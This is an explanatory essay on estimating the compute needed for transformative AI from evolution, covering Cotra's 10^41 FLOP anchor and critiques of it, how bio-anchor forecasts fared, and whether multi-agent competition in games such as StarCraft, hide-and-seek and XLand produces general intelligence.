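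Watson's version combines the two views. He accepts that the Earth took a long time to respond to some steps. Oxygen built up only about half a billion years after photosynthesis began to release it, and cells with nuclei took at least another billion years to lead to large animals. If nothing further could happen during 1.5 billion years of such delays, the best estimate falls from four hard steps to between two and three. One of these is the appearance of humans, and Watson thinks the others were probably photosynthesis and cells with nuclei.

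Astronomers may be able to test this. If photosynthesis was a hard step, they should almost never find a planet where life has produced an oxygen-rich atmosphere, whereas Mills and colleagues expect such atmospheres to be common on old Earth-like planets. Watson warns that oxygen can also build up without life, so astronomers would need to find gases such as methane alongside it. Neither result would show directly whether brains were hard to evolve.

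### How much luck adds to the computation

Luck matters to AI forecasts because some of them use the computation in evolution's search as an upper limit on what human-level AI would need. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* re-examines the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimate of this limit, 10⁴¹ FLOP. If intelligence evolves on a fraction p of planets like Earth, engineers would need to simulate about 1/p planets before it evolved on one, and the limit would become 10⁴¹/p. Under Hard Intelligence, that is 10¹⁰⁴¹ FLOP, which is too high to be useful.

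Hanson estimates that civilisations that expand through space arise about once per million galaxies. If each galaxy has about 10¹¹ stars with one suitable planet each, the chance per planet is about 1 in 10¹⁷. Intelligence may be much more common than that, because some of the barriers to expansion could come after intelligence evolves. But if all the unlikely steps came before intelligence, simulating whole planets would add 17 orders of magnitude to the compute estimate, for a total of 10⁵⁸ FLOP.

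If the luck came from several hard steps, however, simulating one planet for longer would be more efficient than starting again on many planets. In Carter's model, the chance of completing n hard steps grows as the nth power of the time available. With four steps, doubling the time makes success 16 times as likely, while doubling the number of planets only makes it twice as likely. If the four steps are equally hard and a planet like Earth has a 1 in 10¹⁷ chance of success, one simulated planet would have an even chance if it stayed habitable for about 30,000 times as long. The correction would then be between four and five orders of magnitude instead of 17. With two equally hard steps it would be between eight and nine, and with nine it would be just over two.

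This saving disappears if nearly all the difficulty was in one step, and timing can't rule that out. It also disappears if evolution gets only one chance. Shulman and Bostrom describe a planet where the first nervous systems arise quickly but have a design that can't lead to human intelligence, and then occupy every niche where a better design might have evolved. Running that planet for longer wouldn't produce human intelligence, so the engineers would have to start again.

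Many of the hard steps may not matter to engineers at all. They already have computers, so they don't need to evolve photosynthesis or cells with nuclei, and Cotra's figure counts only the computation done by nervous systems. The correction should therefore include only luck in the evolution of nervous systems and brains. Here is how the different views would change the estimate:

| View | Change to the estimate | Result |
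|---|---|---|
| Self-indication | some orders of magnitude at most | somewhere above 10⁴¹ FLOP, or unchanged |
| Self-sampling, with all the luck before nervous systems | none | 10⁴¹ FLOP |
| No hard steps, and brains had to wait for oxygen | at most two or three times lower | about 4 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP or more |
| Four equally hard steps, 1 in 10¹⁷ overall, in one long run | 30,000 times higher | 3 × 10⁴⁵ FLOP |
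| One chance per planet, at 1 in 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ times higher | 10⁵⁸ FLOP |
| Hard Intelligence | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times higher | 10¹⁰⁴¹ FLOP |

The third row assumes that engineers could leave out the first 600 million years of a billion-year count of nervous systems, because most of that time was spent waiting. The fourth row probably overstates the correction, because it includes steps that engineers could skip. If human intelligence were the only one of those four steps left to take, the correction would be about the same size, since that step alone would still take tens of thousands of times as long as animals have existed.

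Someone who accepts self-indication can mostly ignore the last three rows. For everyone else, the evidence from octopuses and crows makes those rows less likely but doesn't rule them out, because the lucky step could have been the first nervous systems or the final step to humans. Shulman notes that under self-sampling the evidence shifts the odds only moderately, so the answer still depends on prior beliefs. A forecaster who starts with a 20% probability of a very hard step in the evolution of brains might reasonably end up at 10%, and has to assign that 10% to estimates far above 10⁴¹ FLOP.

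## What do evolution-anchored estimates say about the compute needed for AI?

Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to predict when a developer could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated that imitating every nervous system since neurons first evolved would take 10⁴¹ FLOP, though luck might push this estimate upwards. An evolution anchor is an estimate of AI's compute needs based on this figure.

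### How Cotra got 10⁴¹ FLOP

Cotra multiplied the number of animals alive at a time by the computation each one performs and by the time since the first neurons:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Cotra's estimate treats the animals as nematodes, or at least as animals with equally small nervous systems. The best-studied nematode species has about 7,500 synapses, so 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal allows roughly one operation per second for each synapse. Together the nematodes perform 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Today's seven billion people perform nearly as much, 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, if a human brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. But there were hardly any humans for most of evolutionary history, and nematodes were probably always plentiful, so Cotra used the nematode total for all animals.

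The time is also rounded. She dates neurons to about 600 million years ago, or 1.9 × 10¹⁶ seconds. A factor of two hardly matters here, because the number of worms is uncertain by a factor of ten either way and the conversion from nerves to FLOP/s is far more uncertain. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a 2023 draft by Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt, cites estimates for the human brain that range from 10¹² to 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

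The evolution anchor was one of six in Cotra's report. Three of the others assume a network that does about as much arithmetic per second as a brain, and differ in how long the network must act before anyone can tell how well it did. She weighted each anchor by how likely she thought it was to be about right, given the algorithms of 2020:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
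| Lifetime | AI learns somewhat less efficiently than a child growing up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Tasks last seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The network has as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Tasks last hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Tasks last months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
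| Evolution | AI training is about as efficient as natural selection | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | AI needs more than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

The evolution anchor is therefore roughly a soft upper bound in her model. She thought a reader could defend a 25% chance that AI needs more compute than that, but not a 50% chance.

Cotra thought engineers could search more efficiently than evolution did. The size of a natural population depends on how many animals a habitat can feed, and she thought natural populations were far larger than a search designed to save computation would use. Reproductive success is also a much noisier test of ability than one engineers could design. She still left the median at 10⁴¹, partly because she had spent less time on this anchor than on any other. She also suspected that the count was too low in other ways, since it omits the cells that did a neuron's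 job before neurons existed, and in the tiniest animals simulating the DNA might take more arithmetic than simulating the nerves. Lowering the median by several orders of magnitude would also have put it below the long-horizon anchor, which assumes better algorithms than evolution's, and she wanted to leave room for researchers who think AI needs more compute than evolution used. Only the concern about DNA and early cells is about what evolution did. Her other reasons are about keeping the set of anchors coherent, so 10⁴¹ isn't her best guess at the compute an efficient rerun of evolution would need.

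### Shulman and Bostrom's range

Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate in 2012, starting from insects. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each, as in a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to include all other animals with nervous systems, for a total of 10²⁵ neurons alive at a time. They then asked how fast a computer would have to be to simulate a billion years of these neurons in one year.

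The compute needed to simulate a neuron depends on how detailed the simulation is. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the electrical currents through the cell's membrane, takes 1.2 million, and splitting each cell into many compartments adds three or four orders of magnitude. Modelling whole groups of neurons at once takes two or three orders of magnitude less compute than the simple model, so a neuron could require anywhere from 1 to 10¹⁰ FLOP/s.

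Shulman and Bostrom give the result as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. Their inputs give a narrower range:

- lowest: 10²⁵ neurons × 1 FLOP/s × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ FLOP/s
- highest: 10²⁵ neurons × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s × 10⁹ = 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s

The top of this range matches the published one, but the bottom is a thousand times higher, at 10³⁴ FLOP/s. To get the published low end of 10³¹, simulating a neuron would have to take only a thousandth of a FLOP per second, and all the neuron models listed in the source need more than that. The correction strengthens the published conclusion. According to the same source, the fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and computers gained an order of magnitude about every 6.7 years. A century of this growth would add 15 orders of magnitude and reach about 10³¹, which is three orders short of the corrected low end.

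Over a year, the corrected speeds come to between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP, so Cotra's total is just below the bottom of the range. Part of the difference comes from the neuron counts. A nematode of the best-studied species has 302 neurons, so Cotra's worms have a total of 3 × 10²³ neurons, about a thirtieth of Shulman and Bostrom's figure, and each neuron takes about 33 FLOP/s to simulate. At that rate, Shulman and Bostrom's 10²⁵ neurons would take about 10⁴³ FLOP over a billion years. The two independent counts therefore agree to within a factor of about a hundred. The other ten orders of magnitude come from uncertainty about how much of a neuron's behaviour a simulation has to reproduce, which counting animals more carefully won't reduce.

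### The cost of simulating a world

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, objects that a rerun of evolution would have to simulate the surroundings that animals' neurons respond to as well as the neurons themselves, just as a Go program has to keep track of the board. He didn't know how large the error from leaving out the surroundings was, but thought it could be many orders of magnitude.

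Cotra assumed that running the environment would take less computation than running the agents. Text and images take almost no computation to supply, and she understood that video-game engines use about as much as the programs that play them. In a world full of agents, the other agents can be copies of the same model.

The examples in Sempere's post take far less compute than the 10⁴¹ FLOP anchor. Minecraft needs about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, and Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running it for a billion years would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Sempere also mentions a 60-petaflop supercomputer built for weather forecasting, which would use 2 × 10³³ FLOP in a billion years, about a fifty-millionth of the anchor. But one Minecraft world can't hold 10²¹ worms, so the total compute depends on how much simulated environment each animal needs.

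A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post tried to estimate the compute needed to simulate the environment. If the brains need 10²⁵ FLOP/s, adding 4 × 10²⁴ for the environment would not change the order of magnitude. Spread over the Earth's surface, this gives about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per square metre, or a powerful graphics card for each 10-by-10-metre square. The commenter thought this was probably enough for a detailed physical world. However, it leaves only a few thousand FLOP/s for each worm, and giving every worm a modest graphics card would raise the total compute by seven orders of magnitude, to 10⁴⁸ FLOP. Sempere doubted that the squares would fit together so easily, since animals and objects move between them and the world has to stay consistent.

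The estimates have no obvious upper limit. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a blogger who estimated that simulating life down to its atoms would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP, even at an implausibly low one operation per atom per second. Shulman and Bostrom think a copy of nature is unlikely to be the best place to evolve intelligence. Ancestral environments rewarded fast instincts and sharp eyesight, while an artificial one could reward reasoning directly. This is plausible, but it requires guessing which parts of the natural environment evolution could have done without. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the least detailed world that might produce intelligence, and gave up partly for this reason.

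The objection matters most to anyone who treats 10⁴¹ as a firm ceiling. The commenter did not, and said that raising the anchor by six orders of magnitude would hardly change the forecast. After learning that some readers put a lot of probability near the anchor, the commenter agreed that the budget needed much closer scrutiny.

### Energy as a check

Sunlight limits how much computing life can have done. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the forecaster Ege Erdil started from the 4 × 10²⁴ joules that Earth receives from the Sun each year. He divided that energy by the Landauer limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing one bit of information. He then made rough reductions because nature is far from that limit and most sunlight does not power computation. His result was 10⁴⁵ FLOP over a billion years.

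Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the Landauer limit with a human's computational efficiency. The average joule that reaches the Earth surely supports less computation than the average joule that a human uses, so a human's FLOP per joule should give an upper bound. They got 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the energy of the whole body and 6 × 10⁴⁰ using only the brain's energy. Both estimates are slightly below Cotra's figure, and Ahuja and Schmidt suggest 2 × 10⁴⁰ as a better anchor.

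The published bounds are much lower than sunlight and the brain's efficiency alone would give. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts performs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. A billion years of sunlight is 4 × 10³³ joules, which at that efficiency would support 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP, about three million times the published bound. The spreadsheet calculation presumably also assumes that very little of the energy went into computing. That may well be true, but the result then depends on that assumption rather than on the amount of sunlight.

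Comparing a compute estimate with the available energy can test whether it is physically possible. At the brain's efficiency, Cotra's 10²⁵ FLOP/s would take about 2 × 10¹¹ watts. Lloyd and Reilly estimate that photosynthesis captures 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ watts, so the worms in Cotra's estimate would have needed between 0.02% and 0.2% of that energy. Her figure is physically possible, and a figure a hundred times larger might be too. Ahuja and Schmidt, who did their analysis part-time over two months, say that converting energy into FLOP may be fundamentally flawed.

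### Selection that had nothing to do with intelligence

Evolution had no goal of producing intelligence, and Shulman and Bostrom list ways in which its search was inefficient from an engineer's point of view. Much of selection went into contests between immune systems and parasites. Bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often works against them, and in a very dangerous place an animal may die before it benefits from what it has learned. Mutations that have always been lethal also keep occurring.

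Engineers could avoid some of this, but Shulman and Bostrom don't know how much compute that would save. They write that "for aught we know" it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Taking 25 orders off the bottom of their corrected range leaves 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which one of the chips that trained Gigaflow could do in under two minutes. Taking 5 off the top leaves 3 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP, far more than Cotra's anchor, so the range rules out almost nothing.

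The saving in compute also depends on having a test that rewards steps towards intelligence from a worm upwards, and nobody knows how to measure a worm's progress towards human intelligence. Some of the apparent waste may have been useful, because brains may have had to get good at finding food and dodging predators before they could do unrelated things like mathematics.

Jennifer Lin, whose review Ahuja and Schmidt summarise, expects an error in the opposite direction. Evolution searched over brain designs as well as connection strengths. These designs include feedback loops and wiring that changes during life, and Lin thinks they cover a much larger space than the networks of 2020 do. An engineer searching that space might need more computation than the neurons themselves performed, though Lin doesn't estimate how much more.

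### Counting only our ancestors

Cotra's estimate depends on headcount more than on anything else that biologists can measure. Nearly all of the 10⁴¹ FLOP belongs to animals that were not our ancestors, such as worms in the mud whose descendants are still worms. Suppose instead that only the ancestral population counts, with 10⁵ individuals alive at a time, which is the top of the usual range for a vertebrate's effective population size:

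- with nematode brains throughout: 10⁵ × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10²⁵ FLOP
- with human brains throughout: 10⁵ × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10³⁶ FLOP

This arithmetic is illustrative and doesn't estimate how much compute AI needs. The lower figure is about half the compute used to train GPT-4, and the higher figure is one hundred-thousandth of Cotra's.

Our ancestors' brains grew over time. A mouse has about a thousandth as many neurons as a person, so suppose its brain performs 10¹² FLOP/s. If our ancestors had brains like a mouse's for 200 million years and human brains for the last six million, the total is about 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP, nearly all of it from the human-brain period. Earlier ancestors were probably more numerous, but with worm-sized brains, more than 10¹⁴ of them would have to have been alive at a time to match this total.

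Using 10⁵ favors the argument that the search was small, because effective population size understates the number of trials. If ten million ancestors were alive at a time, all these totals would be a hundred times higher.

A bigger problem is that our ancestors evolved among other species with brains of their own, including predators, prey and rivals, much as the hiders in hide-and-seek learned among seekers. If each ancestor needed a thousand other animals with brains like its own, the totals become 10²⁸ and 10³⁹. Nobody knows the right multiplier, but it is presumably far below 10¹⁶, the ratio of 10²¹ worms to 10⁵ ancestors, because most of those worms never came near our ancestors.

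We also know which animals were our ancestors only in hindsight. An engineer starting from something like a worm wouldn't know which lineage would lead to intelligence, and would have to simulate many that didn't. Counting only our ancestors gives the computation evolution would have needed if it had known which lineage to follow and if those animals had needed no others around them. Counting all animals gives a figure close to the computation it actually used.

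| What the estimate covers | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| 10⁵ ancestors with nematode brains | 10²⁵ |
| 10⁵ ancestors with brains that grow to human size | 2 × 10³⁴ |
| 10⁵ ancestors with human brains | 10³⁶ |
| Ahuja and Schmidt's energy bounds | 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
| All animals, counted as nematodes (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |
| All neurons (Shulman and Bostrom, corrected) | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| All animals, with a graphics card for every worm | 10⁴⁸ |
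| Living things and their surroundings, atom by atom | 10⁶⁰ |

### Yudkowsky's objection to anchoring

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks all of these figures are irrelevant. As the blogger Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Yudkowsky objects that scientists working out designs in a laboratory and nematodes eating other nematodes are such different ways of making a mind that the compute used by one is no guide to the compute needed by the other. Yudkowsky also expects progress to come from new kinds of algorithm, which an estimate based on the algorithms of 2020 can't anticipate. Alexander compares this to a Victorian trying to predict the first spaceship by extrapolating the real growth in the size of ships until they are as big as the Moon, when spaceflight actually depended on rockets.

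Ahuja and Schmidt report that Carl Shulman and others have replied that the best algorithms for a given amount of compute tend to be found soon after that compute becomes available. If so, new algorithms result largely from having more hardware, and compute is a reasonable thing to measure. But this wouldn't show that evolution's compute is a good estimate of how much AI needs.

Yudkowsky's objection is a strong reason not to treat 10⁴¹ as a likely value, because engineers and natural selection don't share an efficiency that would make them need similar amounts of compute. It is a weaker reason to reject 10⁴¹ as a ceiling. If someone could rerun evolution, the result wouldn't depend on whether a cleverer method existed. The weak points of the ceiling are the simulated world and the possibility that Earth was lucky, which the objection doesn't address.

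Yudkowsky grudgingly offered a range of his own. Alexander reports that he would put the compute needed for training somewhere between that of evolution, where blind chance eventually finds good designs, and that of a human childhood, where a capable brain makes the most of limited experience. On Cotra's figures, evolution took about 10⁴¹ FLOP and a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 32, so the range is 17 orders of magnitude wide. The largest training runs already fall within it.

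### From a ceiling to a date

Cotra's anchor is 2 × 10¹⁴ times the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4, the largest run in Epoch AI's table. If the compute of the largest run grew fivefold every year, it would reach the anchor about 20 years after Grok 4's release in 2025. At 3.6-fold growth, it would take about 26 years.

This is not a forecast for the mid-2040s, if only because growth can't continue like that on anything resembling current hardware. The A100 chips that trained Gigaflow perform at most 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and draw about 400 watts each. At that efficiency, 10⁴¹ FLOP would take more energy than Earth receives from the Sun in 30,000 years. Chips as efficient as the human brain would still need about 500 years' worth of sunlight.

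Better algorithms would close part of the gap, since Cotra's figure is for 2020 algorithms. But a commenter on Sempere's post pointed out that the algorithmic gains were measured in neural network training, and that the compute needed to simulate a world might not fall as fast.

An upper bound is an amount of compute that would probably be enough, but the amount needed could be much lower. If 10⁴¹ FLOP is a good bound, the requirement could be 10²⁷ or 10⁴⁰, and the bound gives no reason to prefer either. The date when compute is projected to reach the bound is therefore the latest likely date for having enough, provided the trend in compute holds. The anchor can still persuade a sceptic who thinks no amount of compute would be enough, and Sempere found it persuasive for this reason, but it can't sway someone who already expects AI to need much less.

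Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10% and assumed that if AI needed more compute than the anchor's estimate, it wouldn't arrive this century. At that weight, the anchor mostly affects the later decades, and her median hardly depends on it. Epoch AI reports the combined results of all her anchors as about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

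### How Cotra's assumptions have fared

That median, around 2050, now looks too late to most people who make such forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, examines which of her assumptions failed. Cotra was close on company spending and the falling price of compute, but she expected better algorithms to make the same compute go only about 30% further each year, and the actual gain was about 200%. Together with growth in spending and in the length of training runs, this made effective compute grow 10.7-fold a year, compared with the roughly 3.6-fold she had expected.

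Her estimate of algorithmic progress rested mainly on a single study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program halved about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise something nobody has built yet. Researchers now think progress is faster on hard problems, where there is more left to improve, than on an old benchmark. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, also from 2026, collects three estimates for language models. Epoch AI finds that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei guesses a fourfold gain per year, and a 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues finds about threefold. The difference between a 30% and a threefold annual gain compounds to a factor of about 65 over five years.

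The analyst John Crox put measured growth rates into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model and got 2030 as the date for human-level AI. Alexander concludes that the framework was sound but that one badly estimated input made the forecast wrong. Yudkowsky had expected a new kind of algorithm to overturn the trends, and Alexander finds that none has, although Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late.

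*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on LessWrong, disputes this verdict. It argues that Yudkowsky's criticism of the method still stands. It also argues that the hard part of such a forecast is estimating how much compute AI needs, and that Cotra's estimate was seriously wrong. It notes that when the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo built on her model, he replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates. The growth rates can't settle this dispute, because faster growth brings any threshold closer, so a model with a badly wrong threshold can still give a reasonable date.

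Little of this tests the evolution anchor. Alexander notes that the model's results would barely change if it kept only the anchor based on a human brain doing tasks that take hours to days. (He gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but Cotra's figure is 10⁴¹.) The best evidence about the evolution anchor is what AI systems can do with the compute they have had. If evolution ran at 10²⁵ FLOP/s, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 50 seconds of evolution, and AlphaStar's to about a hundredth of a second. Cotra had already observed that if AI training were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were tiny and resembled jellyfish.

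AlphaStar played StarCraft II at a professional level, so gradient training on a narrow game clearly takes many orders of magnitude less compute than evolution took to produce brains. Grok 4 is harder to interpret because it learned from text written by humans, whose brains evolution is estimated to have needed 10⁴¹ FLOP to produce. Its abilities therefore don't show how little compute would be enough for a system that, like evolution, had to start without that text.

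## Would competition alone produce general intelligence if it were scaled up?

AlphaStar could play only StarCraft II. According to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), AlphaZero couldn't play another game without separate training. General intelligence is a different kind of result from a higher rating at one game. More competition might eventually produce it, or the competitors might need something that extra games can't supply.

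### What researchers expect from competition

Leibo and colleagues ask where new abilities come from. Learning and natural selection can both refine a behaviour that already occurs, but a complicated and useful behaviour almost never occurs by accident. Something has to push a learner away from what it already does well, and they think rivals do this. An agent that always chooses the most rewarding behaviour will still end up exploring if its rivals keep changing which behaviour that is. For example, when prey adapt to a hunting method that has worked for generations, the predator has to find another.

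Leibo and colleagues extend the idea beyond competition. In a fishing community, each boat gains by taking more than its share, so the community needs rules. Someone then has to enforce the rules, which everyone would rather leave to others, and whoever does it needs watching too. Each solution creates a new problem inside the group without any outside rival, and they suggest that such problems may have helped to shape human intelligence.

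Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, is more doubtful about competition, although he takes evolution as his model. He proposes "AI-generating algorithms", which would learn a network's architecture, learning rule and training environments instead of having people design them. He calls this the only approach we can be certain works, because it has already worked on Earth. But he says that no amount of self-play in Go, Dota or virtual football will produce an agent that can drive, write poetry or do science. In those games the opponents change, but the board or pitch and the rules stay the same. On Earth, organisms kept adding to the environment that others lived in. For example, gazelles created a niche for cheetahs, which in turn created one for the microbes inside them.

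Clune therefore wants programs that invent environments along with agents. His group's first attempt, POET, trained simulated robots to cross obstacle courses. It occasionally copied a course that some robot could already handle and altered it slightly, then discarded the new course if it was too hard for every robot or too easy for any of them. Robots could also move between courses, and a robot from another course often got past a point where the resident robot was stuck. But POET could make only obstacle courses, and Clune admits that a generator able to express every possible environment might have too large a space to search.

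In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed the bolder hypothesis that maximising reward is enough to produce perception, language, social skill and the other abilities we associate with intelligence. A squirrel that only has to get food must still recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with other squirrels. The hypothesis covers more than competition, since rivals are just one part of the squirrel's surroundings. It depends on an agent's surroundings being rich enough to require all these abilities, and the paper doesn't specify how much experience the agent would need.

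In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that game-playing agents never made the step to open-ended problems in the real world because they learned in closed simulations with one precisely defined reward. Even Silver and Sutton, the best-known advocates of learning by reward, expect the next agents to learn mostly from their own experience, over long periods and from rewards measured in the world, rather than from larger-scale competition in games.

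### How many opponents a game needs

Even within one game, more competition doesn't always bring progress, because players can adapt to one another in circles. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) describe the games that people actually play along two dimensions. One is skill, where better players reliably beat worse ones. The other is style, where players of similar skill can beat one another in a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. They hypothesise that cycles are rare among the very worst and the very best strategies and extremely common in between. This gives a game the shape of a spinning top, with skill as its height and the number of strategies caught in cycles as its width.

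"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that long cycles exist in any game where players can exchange enough information before the result is settled. Suppose each strategy uses its opening moves to signal its own number. Both players can then look up in a shared table who is meant to win, and the designated loser loses on purpose. The table can set any pattern of results, including one huge cycle. In tic-tac-toe, each player can send 5.58 bits before a win or a loss becomes impossible, which is enough for 47 numbered strategies. In Go, each player can send at least 1,000 bits, so Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, or about 10³⁰¹.

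No human would play like this, and such strategies are poor. But a network with random initial weights starts with poor strategies, so it may have to get through the wide part of the top.

Czarnecki and colleagues then work out how many opponents are enough to keep a learner from getting stuck in a cycle. Suppose the strategies fall into layers, so that everything in a higher layer beats everything in a lower one and all cycles lie within layers. A learner that only has to beat its latest rival can circle within one layer for ever, from rock to paper to scissors and back. If it has to beat rock, paper and scissors at once, its next strategy must come from a higher layer. A training method that keeps a fixed number of past strategies, and always adds one that beats them all, therefore can't get stuck if it keeps enough of them. Below the widest layer, it is enough to keep as many as that layer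 contains. Above it, the method needs only as many as there are in the lowest layer its kept strategies still occupy. If the layers from the widest upwards held 1,000, 100 and 10 strategies, 1,000 opponents would be enough for a learner starting at the bottom, and 10 for one starting in the layer of 10.

The need for distinct opponents is therefore greatest at middling skill and shrinks as players improve. This helps explain why projects used such different numbers of opponents. Imitating human games, or searching ahead through possible moves, lets a learner start at a high skill level and skip the levels where it would need the most opponents. AlphaZero searched ahead at every move and trained successfully against only the newest version of itself.

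Czarnecki and colleagues tested the theory on nine games, including Connect Four and Go on a 3 × 3 board. For each game they collected about 1,000 players, mostly by varying how far standard game-playing programs searched ahead, and added some that tried to lose. They then used the results of all the matches to simulate training. The population kept a fixed size and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with the weakest player that could beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size, training reached the strongest players in almost every case.

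Even tic-tac-toe has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ distinct strategies, so a thousand players are a tiny sample, and these tests support the spinning-top shape without establishing it. Some games also have a different shape. In Blotto, where each player secretly divides troops among several battlefields, the number of styles a player has to mix keeps growing with skill, so stronger players need more varied opponents. Nobody knows whether competence in the real world is more like chess or Blotto. Animals at least face many distinct rivals, because their predators, prey and parasites evolved separately from them for millions of years, whereas the members of AlphaStar's league were closely related.

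### Why runs stop producing new skills

Training runs often go a long time without any new behaviour, and there are at least three ways to explain this:

| Explanation | What should restart progress | What else we should see |
|---|---|---|
| Too little compute | A longer run or larger batches in the same game | New skills after long periods without any |
| Nothing left to learn in the environment | A richer environment | More compute and more opponents only polish existing skills |
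| Too few distinct rivals | More varied opponents | Agents that lose to their own earlier versions or to unfamiliar players |

Hide-and-seek gives some support to the compute explanation. The agents never learned ramp defence with the smallest batches, but above a certain size, larger batches hardly changed the number of episodes they needed, so scale worked more like a threshold than a steady source of improvement. After learning ramp defence, the agents took about 270 million more episodes to discover box surfing, more than twice as many as they had needed to learn ramp defence. Anyone who had stopped the run at 300 million episodes would probably have concluded that the agents had nothing more to learn from the game.

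Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their arena allows a limited range of strategies and that training probably won't go beyond the six stages. With less random variation in the set-up, fewer stages appeared, and hiders sometimes settled for carrying a box around as a shield. More compute could not have added the situations missing from the simpler arena.

The best evidence about rivals comes from AlphaStar. Oriol Vinyals and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), trained versions of the system with parts removed. The main agents were weaker without the exploiters. Agents that played only against their latest selves reached a high rating but forgot more, and did badly against some of their own earlier versions. The rivals explanation predicts these results. Removing the human games the agents had started from weakened them much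 more, which fits the idea that imitation lets a learner skip the part of the game with the most cycles. Training against more opponents didn't remove every weakness. Czarnecki and colleagues note that human players found ways to exploit OpenAI Five, even though it had trained partly against past versions of itself.

A run can also stall, whatever its compute, environment or rivals, because the network has become a poor learner, perhaps as a result of the order in which it learned things. Researchers have found that when a new network learns a task while imitating one that has already trained on it, the new network often learns faster and ends up better. A flat curve alone is therefore weak evidence for any of the three explanations in the table, and only changing one thing at a time can separate them.

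### Do the skills carry over?

General intelligence requires skills that work outside the game in which an agent learned them. Baker and colleagues tested for this by training their hide-and-seek agents further on five new tasks in the same simulator. They compared these agents with some that started from random weights and others that had previously trained with a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations.

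| Task | How the hide-and-seek agents did |
|---|---|
| Find a box among six rooms, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both others |
| Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both others |
| Put boxes on marked spots | Slightly better than both others |
| Watch six boxes slide behind a wall and say how many went each way | Slightly worse than the agents with the exploration reward |
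| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as agents from random weights, but slightly slower to learn |

The shelter task gave the most informative result. After hundreds of millions of episodes of a game that rewards building shelters, the agents had no advantage when they had to build one around a cylinder. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents reused what they had learned about perceiving their surroundings but couldn't reuse their skills, which were tangled together in the network. They also tested agents saved at different stages of hide-and-seek. Memory improved with more training, but skill at manipulating objects did not. The differences were all small, and most were based on three training runs per condition.

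XLand did much better. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built each task from a random world, a goal for each player and a set of other players. A goal combines simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. An agent gets a point for every time step in which its goal is met. Some tasks are contests, some require cooperation, and in others the players barely affect one another.

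The training program chose tasks to suit each agent. It let the agent try a proposed task ten times and compared its results with those of a player acting at random. The program rejected the task if the agent already scored well or hardly ever beat the random player. The new agents in each generation began by imitating the best agent from the previous generation, which also became one of their opponents.

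Stooke and colleagues tested their agents on tasks they had kept out of training. They scaled each score against what a fixed set of earlier agents could achieve on the same task, so 100% means matching those agents. After two generations, the best agent scored at least 23% on nine tasks out of ten and at least 79% on half of them. After five, these figures were 82% and 112%. The final agent scored at least one point out of a possible 900, a low threshold, on 95% of the tasks, and a human couldn't have scored on the rest. It could also play simple versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, which it hadn't been trained on.

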